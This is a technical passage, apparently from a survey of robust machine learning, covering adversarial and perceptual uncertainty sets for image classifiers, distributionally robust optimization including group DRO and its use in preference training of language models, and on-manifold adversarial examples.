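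Training on ℓ∞ changes improved robustness to the held-out attacks more at a small radius than at a large one. The average score over those attacks was 14.0 for an ordinary network, 42.3 after training at a radius of 4 levels, and 31.8 at 32 levels. Over the same increase in radius, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen a large radius and lowered the average over the held-out attacks. Training on ℓ2 changes gave a higher average of 50.7. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

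Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around a larger collection of 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function A that draws a distortion onto an image x, with adjustable numbers δ that control the details. The uncertainty set is

$$S(x) = \{A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

This set is still a norm ball, but it contains settings for the distortion instead of pixel changes. In the "wood" attack, δ shapes a pattern of concentric rings laid over the picture. In "snow" it sets the brightness of each snowflake, and in "elastic" it bends the image. The function is differentiable, so an attacker can run the usual gradient search over δ, which makes the attacks much stronger than random snow or warping. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a study with people to check that the distorted images kept their meaning.

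The main score is the average accuracy over eight of the attacks. The table shows some ImageNet results as percentages. ResNet-50, ViT and ConvNeXt are network designs, and DINOv2 is a large model that learned from images without labels.

| Model | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack at 4 levels | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ radius 8 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
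| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ radius 4 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no worst-case training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, no worst-case training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

For a fixed network design, norm-ball training gave some robustness to the held-out attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 points. (Casper and colleagues found an ImageNet model that such training made more vulnerable to held-out attacks.) ConvNeXt-V2-large beat both robust ResNets on the held-out attacks, even though it had no resistance to ℓ∞ changes. It differs from them in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result, but it does show that a model can resist the held-out attacks better than these ResNets without being robust in a norm ball.

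An average also hides how poorly a model does under the worst attack. The ResNet-50 trained with ℓ∞ changes got 23.9% of images right under the wood attack but 0.7% under "kaleidoscope", which lays coloured polygons over the picture. An attacker who could choose among the attacks would reduce its accuracy to at most 0.7%.

Additions to norm-ball training that take little extra compute can improve robustness to failures outside the ball. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at radius 4 with PixMix, a technique that mixes other pictures into the training images. The held-out score was 15.0% with PixMix alone, 37.3% with ℓ∞ training alone and 45.1% with both. Adding PixMix to ℓ∞ training also raised ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

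It is less certain that such scores predict failures in use, because all the distortions are synthetic. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to common synthetic distortions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data.

### Perceptual distance as a broader set

Instead of listing attacks, developers could try to include every change that people don't notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It runs both images through a neural network and compares the activations:

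$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Here φ(x) is a long vector of the activations at every layer, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The uncertainty set contains every image within a chosen distance ε of the original. Projecting onto this set is hard, so the adversary searches for a high value of

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

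The second term is zero inside the set and a growing penalty outside it. Training uses a fast version of this search, which sometimes ends slightly outside the set.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgement by showing people pairs of images, an original and an attacked version, for one second each and asking whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers for each attack correlated at 0.94 with its average LPIPS distance when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier. The ℓ2 distance correlated less closely with the answers than even LPIPS with an untrained network.

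On ImageNet-100, perceptual training gave 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks that were not used in that training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, bending, recolouring and changes to the compressed image. ℓ2 training gave 12.3% and ℓ∞ training 0.5%. The perceptually trained network was somewhat less accurate than specialised networks against the attacks they were trained on. Against ℓ∞ changes, it scored 45.0%, compared with 55.7% for the ℓ∞-trained network. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptual network had 27.8% union accuracy, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of all four test attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

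The size of the sets explains this result. A norm ball would need a huge radius to contain bent and recoloured images, and a radius that large ruins training. Equally noticeable attacks have similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate LPIPS radius contains them all. Nearly all the images on which an ℓ2 or bending attack could succeed were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing a broad set than for robustness carrying over to failures outside it.

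Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks are a harder test because they use coloured polygons and wood rings, which are plainly visible, so a set of unnoticeable changes may not contain them. Perceptual training still helped, but only a little. On a hundred ImageNet classes, it averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-ball training.

Finding the worst cases in a broad set is also hard, and so is training a network to withstand them. Perceptual training made the networks resistant to several narrower attacks, but not to attacks from the broader perceptual set it was supposed to cover. Under the full-strength perceptual attack, accuracy fell to 2.4% for the most robust ImageNet-100 network and 9.8% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

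Another objection is that LPIPS is itself a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that distances built from deep features inherit their sensitivity to adversarial changes, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raises the same problem for the use of LPIPS in training. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates successful attacks on leading perceptual measures. The set misses a real attack if a tiny change produces a large distance, and training can lead to invariance-based errors if an obvious change produces a small one.

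The human study partly addresses this objection because it included images from the perceptual attacks themselves, but it didn't include attacks designed to cause errors in the distance measure. Ghazanfari and colleagues built a measure with a mathematical limit on how fast it can change as the image changes. Their guarantee covers only changes within an ℓ2 ball, so it again depends on a norm.

A distance can treat directions differently without coming from a large network. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines the set through a threat function that rates each change based on the image being changed. An ordinary norm is the special case where the rating depends only on the change. According to the paper, any choice of threat function trades the stability of the model's answer against its correctness, so invariance-based errors remain possible.

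### A bound on the gap

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when low loss on a known set should carry over to a larger, unknown one. They call the training set of attacks the source (S) and the attacker's set the target (T), and assume that T contains S. By this definition, an attack already in S isn't unforeseen, and they note that the LPIPS set contains a large part of the attacks in the perceptual experiments.

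Write R_S and R_T for the worst-case losses over the two sets, and R̂_S for the loss that developers can measure on their training examples. Then

$$R_T - \hat{R}_S = (R_T - R_S) + (R_S - \hat{R}_S)$$

The second bracket is the familiar gap between training examples and new ones. The first comes from the change of attack. To bound it, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of the features over a set N as

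$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

This is the furthest apart that two members of the same set can push the features, averaged over the data. Suppose the classifier's output changes at most σ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most ρ times as fast as the output. The worst point in T(x) and the worst point in S(x) both lie in T(x), so their losses differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features. On average, this gives

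$$R_T - R_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

Developers can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. The bound becomes useful if there is an increasing function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration, and s approaches 0 as its argument does. Reducing variation over S then lowers the bound for T. Such a function doesn't always exist. For example, if S contains only the original image, variation over S is always zero, however large the variation over T is. Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable s exists for linear feature extractors and unions of norm balls, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others.

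This leads to a training objective with an added penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The penalty has weight λ and uses a second gradient search to find the two members of the set whose features differ most. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes, it raised union accuracy over a range of larger and different attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%. Accuracy on the source attack rose slightly, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%.

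The penalty worked better with perceptual training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Union accuracy over the four narrower attacks rose only slightly, from 27.8% to 28.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that adding the penalty to perceptual training raised their held-out score from 26.2% to 29.5%.

The theory gives limited support for these gains. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether s exists for neural networks. They plotted source against target variation for 315 saved versions of their networks, and in each case a straight line bounded the points from above. Its slope was 1.72 when the ℓ∞ radius doubled from 8 to 16 levels, but 16.12 when the source was an ℓ2 ball and the target added an ℓ∞ ball. A small variation over the ℓ2 ball therefore guarantees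 little about the ℓ∞ ball. The lines also apply only to the attacks plotted, and an unforeseen attack could have a much steeper line.

### Adding attacks later, or cleaning the input

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to adapt an existing model when a new kind of attack appears, rather than how to choose one set that covers every attack. Such adaptation helps only after someone has discovered the attack.

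Other methods try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that this cleaning defends well against unseen kinds of change, while adversarial training, including the perceptual kind, works mainly against the attacks used in training. However, adversarial training held up better than earlier cleaning methods against different attacks within the same ℓ∞ ball.

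## Should the set contain inputs or whole distributions?

A system can fail because the mix of inputs changes, even when each input is ordinary. Suppose most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average, but fails if many later photographs show waterbirds on land. Norm balls around the training photographs offer little protection, because the new photographs aren't small alterations of the old ones.

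Distributionally robust optimization deals with such changes by making each member of the uncertainty set a whole distribution of inputs and labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here P is the distribution of the training data, D measures how far another distribution Q is from P, and ρ is the radius. Training minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within ρ of P. If D is a divergence, the adversary can only change how often the existing examples occur, whereas a Wasserstein distance also lets it move examples to new points. Instead of using a distance, developers can allow every mixture of a few groups they define.

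### One model, several worst cases

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 95% of cases and 2 on the other 5%. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195.

If the adversary can multiply the weight of any case by up to 10, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst tenth of the cases. Half of these cases have a loss of 2 and half have a loss of 0.1, so the expected loss is 1.05. If the 5% form a group and the adversary can choose any mixture of groups, it puts all the weight on that group, and the expected loss is 2.

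The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best-known way to limit reweighting. It is the average of ln(q/p) under Q, where p and q are the probabilities of a case under P and Q. With a KL radius of 0.5, the adversary can raise the share of bad cases from 5% to about 38%, which gives an expected loss of about 0.82. The losses of 0.195, 0.82, 1.05 and 2 all come from the same model and differ only because of the choice of set.

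### Why reweighting may change nothing

Write r = q/p for the weight that the adversary gives to an example. A divergence ball limits the average of f(r) over the data, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and the adversary solves

$$\max_{r\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_P[r\,L] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]\le\rho,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[r]=1$$

The KL divergence uses f(r) = r ln r, which makes the worst-case weights proportional to exp(L/τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius. In the example, each bad case gets about 11.5 times the weight of a good one. An input that never occurs under P can't occur under Q either, so every distribution in the set contains only realizable inputs if the data do, but none can contain a new kind of failure.

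Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that worst-case training over distributions can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversary shifts as much weight as it can onto the misclassified examples. For a given KL radius, the worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the error rate on the original data. With a radius of 0.5, an original error rate of 5% becomes about 38%, and one of 10% becomes about 50%. Because the worst-case rate rises with the original rate, the classifier with the fewest errors on the original data also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless that rate is already 100%.

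Real training uses a smoother loss, because counting errors gives no useful gradient. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved two more theorems for this case:

- With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, worst-case training has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best ordinary classifier. This holds for several common losses, including cross-entropy.
- With limited data and two classes, any point where worst-case training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to examples the model gets badly wrong. Some of those examples may simply have the wrong label.

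The researchers attribute this to the difference between the training loss and the error rate, and to a set that is too flexible because the weight of every example can change independently. They propose sorting the data into groups and letting only the proportions of the groups change. In tests with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5, this lowered the worst-case error rate over such changes in 11 of 12 comparisons with ordinary training. On a dataset of letters, grouping lowered that rate from 36.6% to 22.5%, whereas the unrestricted divergence ball lowered it only to 34.7%. Grouping also raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

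### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group sets to large networks. They allowed every mixture of the groups, with no limit on how far the proportions could move. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\max_{q}\sum_{g} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L] = \max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L]$$

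Here q_g is the share of group g, and P_g is the distribution of examples within it. The groups were defined by the label and a feature that tends to go with it in the data. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, the groups were waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land. In CelebA, they were defined by hair colour and gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, they were defined by the answer and whether negation words such as "never" were present.

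Training keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Increase the weight of its group, by more if the loss is high, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Group training adds less than 5% to the running time, but at first it achieved little. On CelebA, it reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. The networks had fitted almost every training example, so the training loss was close to zero even in groups where they did badly on new examples, and the adversary had no high-loss group to emphasise.

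Group training helped once the networks were trained with regularisation, which restricts how closely a network can fit its training data. On CelebA, a strong penalty on large parameters stopped the networks from fitting every example. Ordinary training then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one, and its worst-group accuracy was 40.4% on the training data and 37.8% on the test data, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for group training. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where the penalty did not.

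Small groups still generalised worse than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The table compares the best settings of each method, as percentages of test examples classified correctly. "Equal weights" means sampling every group equally often.

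| Dataset | Examples in smallest group | Average: ordinary | Average: group training | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal weights | Worst group: group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, and therefore much of the benefit there came from knowing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal weights did worse than ordinary training, because some groups are harder to learn than others and a group's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty.

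These gains require someone to suspect the right feature in advance and label the training examples by it. Supplementary experiments suggest that the groups needn't be perfect. But if a kind of case is missing from every group, no mixture of the groups will cover it.

### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving examples. Moving an original example z₀ to a point z has cost c(z, z₀), such as the squared distance between them. If changing a label has infinite cost, the adversary can change only inputs.

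If each example may move a distance of up to ρ, the average distance moved is also at most ρ. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ limits only this average, so it contains every distribution that the per-example limits allow and is an outer relaxation of them. It also contains distributions in which nine tenths of the examples stay where they are and the rest each move 10ρ.

Searching this set directly is too hard for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed radius with a price γ on movement. The adversary then maximises

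$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,z)] - \gamma\,W_c(Q,P)$$

Since W_c is the cost of the cheapest plan for turning P into Q, the adversary can choose Q and the plan together. Any choice of destinations for the examples defines some distribution Q, so each example can pick its own destination without regard to the others. The problem splits into a separate search for each example:

$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\gamma W_c(Q,P)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)\big], \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)=\max_z\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

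The worst case over distributions is now a perturbation of each training point, much like ordinary adversarial training, except that no example has a fixed radius. If the loss rises linearly with slope g and the penalty is γ times the squared distance, the worst-case perturbation has length g/(2γ). With γ = 2, an example with slope 4 moves by 1, and an example with slope 1 moves by 0.25. In a norm ball, both would move the full radius.

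For each example, training takes gradient steps on the input to increase L − γc, then updates the model on the resulting input. With 15 steps, this took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

The penalised form also gives a guarantee. For any Q within radius ρ, the movement penalty is at most γρ, so the expected loss under Q is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. With n training examples, the following holds with high probability for every ρ and γ at once:

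$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i) + \varepsilon_n$$

This theorem requires a bounded loss. Developers must also find the true maximum in φ_γ, and a gradient search is guaranteed to find it only if L − γc has a single peak. It does when the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is larger than the gradient's maximum rate of change. A large γ means small movements, so the method gives reliable certificates only for modest changes. Networks with the common ReLU activation don't satisfy the smoothness condition because their gradients jump, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

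The error term ε_n shrinks as the amount of data grows, but Sinha and colleagues warn that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots. A similar bound for a fixed test set has no such term, but it covers only perturbations of the examples in that set.

In the MNIST experiment, L − γc had a single peak for 98% of the training examples. With a larger budget for the adversary, it did not have a single peak for more than 10% of them. The trained network matched or beat other adversarially trained networks against small attacks but did worse against large ones.

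A control task gave more direct evidence of robustness to a changed environment. The program had to keep a pole balanced on a cart for up to 400 steps, and the adversary perturbed the states it reached during training. In tests with a heavier pole than in training, the ordinary program lasted 150.1 steps on average and the robust one 334.0. With stronger gravity, they lasted 189.8 and 398.5.

### Choosing the distance and the radius

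Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, offer a way to compare these sets. When the radius ρ is small, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] + g(\rho)\,S(L)$$

where g is √ρ for smooth divergences such as KL and ρ for the other sets they consider. The factor S is the sensitivity, the rate at which the expected loss rises as the adversary gains room. Each kind of set has its own S, and worst-case training trades the average loss against it. The table applies their formulas to the model with losses of 0.1 and 2.

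| Uncertainty set | Sensitivity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL and other smooth divergences | Proportional to the standard deviation of the loss | Standard deviation 0.41 |
| Limit on the total change in probability | Half the gap between highest and lowest loss | 0.95 |
| Limit on how much any weight can grow | Average loss minus lowest loss | 0.095 |
| Mixture of the data and its worst tenth | Average of the worst tenth minus overall average | 0.855 |

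For the simplest Wasserstein distance, which weights moved probability by how far it moves, the sensitivity is the largest rise in loss per unit of distance from any data point to any other point.

A decision can be robust by one of these measures and fragile by another. Gotoh and colleagues show this with a shop that must choose how much stock to order. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high, and running short is expensive. The order with the lowest average cost is 24 units. With a chi-square divergence, another smooth divergence, the robust order is 44, which protects against rare high demand. With a limit on how much any weight can grow, the robust order is 18. Sensitivity under this limit depends on the gap between the average cost and the lowest possible cost, so the robust order narrows that gap but makes the most expensive outcomes worse. By the chi-square measure, ordering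 18 units is less robust than ordering 24.

The simplest Wasserstein set leaves the plain order unchanged over a wide range of radii, because sensitivity under this set is the same for every sensible order. Such conflicts don't always arise. In a second example, choosing a portfolio of shares, using either of two different sets reduced sensitivity under both.

To choose the radius, Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem for many values and plotting average cost against sensitivity. In the shop with the chi-square set, the plain order earns an expected profit of 13.2 with a sensitivity of 211. A radius of 0.114 lowers the sensitivity to 190 and the profit to 10.3. Raising the radius to 1.7 lowers the sensitivity only to 186 but cuts the profit to 3.3. The user still has to choose the radius, but the plot shows where increasing it further gives up too much profit for a small reduction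 in sensitivity.

Other researchers choose the smallest radius for which the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Gotoh and colleagues object that this level is unrelated to the decision being made and gives no reason to expect good performance on new data. Cross-validation tests several radii on data held out from training, but if it compares only average loss, it ignores the benefit that justified a robust method. Hu, Niu and colleagues suggest using held-out data to estimate both the ordinary error and the variation between groups. With either approach, the developer must still decide how much average performance to give up. The sensitivity formulas are also approximations for small radii, and Gotoh and colleagues did not test them on neural networks.

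### Uses in training language models

Researchers have begun to apply these sets to the data used to train language models on which replies people prefer. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The concern is that users' preferences may differ from those in the training data.

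Their KL version gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,z_i) + \rho\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z L(\theta,z_i)\|_2^2}$$

The penalty approximates the effect of moving every example a short way in the direction that increases its loss fastest, so training needs no separate search for perturbed examples.

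In a small test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one setting of the KL version raised scores for instruction following from 0.62 to 0.75 and for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered a multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. They lacked the computing power to run the Wasserstein version at that size.

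The benchmark gains are weak evidence of robustness to changed preferences, because the preferences in that experiment came from a reward model rather than people, and the benchmarks mostly measure ability. The theorem about steeper losses also applies to the KL version, since DPO uses a logistic loss on a single score for each pair. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving more weight to hard pairs. Robustness also needs more data in theory. Its proven error bound shrinks with n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4.

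*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar extension of REBEL, another preference-training algorithm. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that the distance assigned between two texts may not match how similar people consider them.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses group sets to teach models to reason. It sorts mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. No one has to label the groups, and a problem changes group as the model improves. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of benchmark problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 56.31% to 63.70%.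 In a smaller study, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

Panaganti and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model more practice attempts on some groups than on others, while keeping the total the same. This raised the first figure to 62.27%, almost as much as changing the weights did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from focusing training on problems where the model still has something to learn. Both methods only redistribute training among problems already in the dataset, whereas sampling prompts from a generative model can add new ones.

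## Can a learned model of the data keep the set realistic?

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, and only a tiny fraction look like handwritten digits. Digits vary in far fewer ways than pixels do, for example in slant, stroke thickness or the size of a loop. Researchers call the thin region where natural data lie the data manifold. A norm ball around a digit extends in all 784 directions, most of which lead away from the manifold. An uncertainty set that stays on the manifold leaves out the static but can still contain large changes that look natural, such as a different slant.

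Nobody has a formula for the manifold of handwritten digits or photographs, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, a network that learns from examples how to produce new ones. Its decoder G turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into an image, and its encoder finds a code for a given image. (The code belongs to the generator and is not a latent state of the classifier.) The uncertainty set contains every image that the decoder makes from a code close to that of x:

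$$U(x) = \{G(z+\zeta) : \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta\}, \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$$

Training then minimises the worst loss over this set:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\, G(\mathrm{enc}(x)+\zeta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The set is still a norm ball, but in the space of codes instead of pixels. Each round of training works as it does for pixels, except that the adversary follows the gradient back through both the classifier and the decoder and changes the code instead of the image. The classifier then trains on the final decoded image with the original label.

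If the classifier mislabels the decoded image although the true label has not changed, the image is an on-manifold adversarial example.

### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared attacks that stay on the data manifold with attacks that leave it. They created FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they wrote the program that draws the letters, they knew the manifold of FONTS exactly. They also used EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (faces).

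For these three datasets they had to learn the manifold, so they trained VAE-GANs, generators that combine an encoder and a decoder with another network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones. They trained a separate generator for each class, because a decoder trained only on 5s should turn any nearby code into another 5.

To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, they altered images within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and looked for the nearest point on the manifold. On FONTS, they adjusted the letter's position, shear, size and rotation to match the altered image as closely as possible. The best match was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dataset and got the same result.

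They attribute this to training, which has already made the loss low along the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in a direction that points off the manifold. Searching on the manifold was harder but also found errors. It made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

### Is on-manifold robustness the same as accuracy?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to get new examples right. An on-manifold adversarial example could have turned up in the test set, so getting it wrong is an ordinary mistake.

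They tested this by training classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often. The link between test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images did not closely enough resemble the real images the classifier got wrong.

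If the claim is right, on-manifold training should improve accuracy on unaltered images. It did so clearly on FONTS, especially with few training images, and also on EMNIST. The benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were less accurate. Replacing the generator with an adversary that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that the generator's inaccuracy had limited the gain there.

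The argument depends on a strict definition by Stutz and colleagues, who count an altered image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one. They therefore question the task Tsipras and colleagues used to prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the adversary in that task shifts the weak features so far that the other label becomes more probable. The theorem still holds, but that adversary's uncertainty set contains inputs whose true label has changed.

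A more exact test needs a data manifold with a known formula. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere each input point lies on. The adversary takes a gradient step and then rescales the point to its original length, so the point stays on its sphere and its true label can't change.

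A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but the adversary still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors have to be this close unless they are extraordinarily rare. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from other points, they should form a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. A point's position along the axis through the poles roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap that holds 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, so the average point is only about 0.10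 away from it. In general, for an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ of a bell curve beyond it. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21. Networks of three designs all came close to this limit.

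The spheres support the claim in one respect, since every on-manifold failure is an error on a possible input and the distance to the nearest one depends on the true error rate. But that rate may be far too low for any test set to detect. On the spheres, a search found errors in a model that had answered correctly on twenty million inputs.

Ordinary training can even create such errors. When the researchers started a simpler network from a solution with no errors and kept training it, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the adversary could find errors. These errors were avoidable, because the same design reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also reports a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, built from a modest amount of data using features that reflect distances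 between points.

The geometry of real images limits robustness less than that of spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore permits much more robustness than that network has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, also says the sphere result alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice.

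### Learning the changes from pairs of images

A generator of whole images has to learn everything about the data. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, gave it a smaller task, which was to learn only how images change. Their method needs pairs that each contain a clean image x and a changed version x̃, such as the same scene in different light. The generator g takes a clean image and a code, and produces a changed image. The uncertainty set is

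$$S(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder takes both images of a pair and produces a code. The decoder learns to rebuild the changed image from this code and the clean image. A penalty keeps the code close to what another part of the network predicts from the clean image alone. After training, the generator can therefore apply changes to images that have no changed version. The formula above measures the code relative to that prediction.

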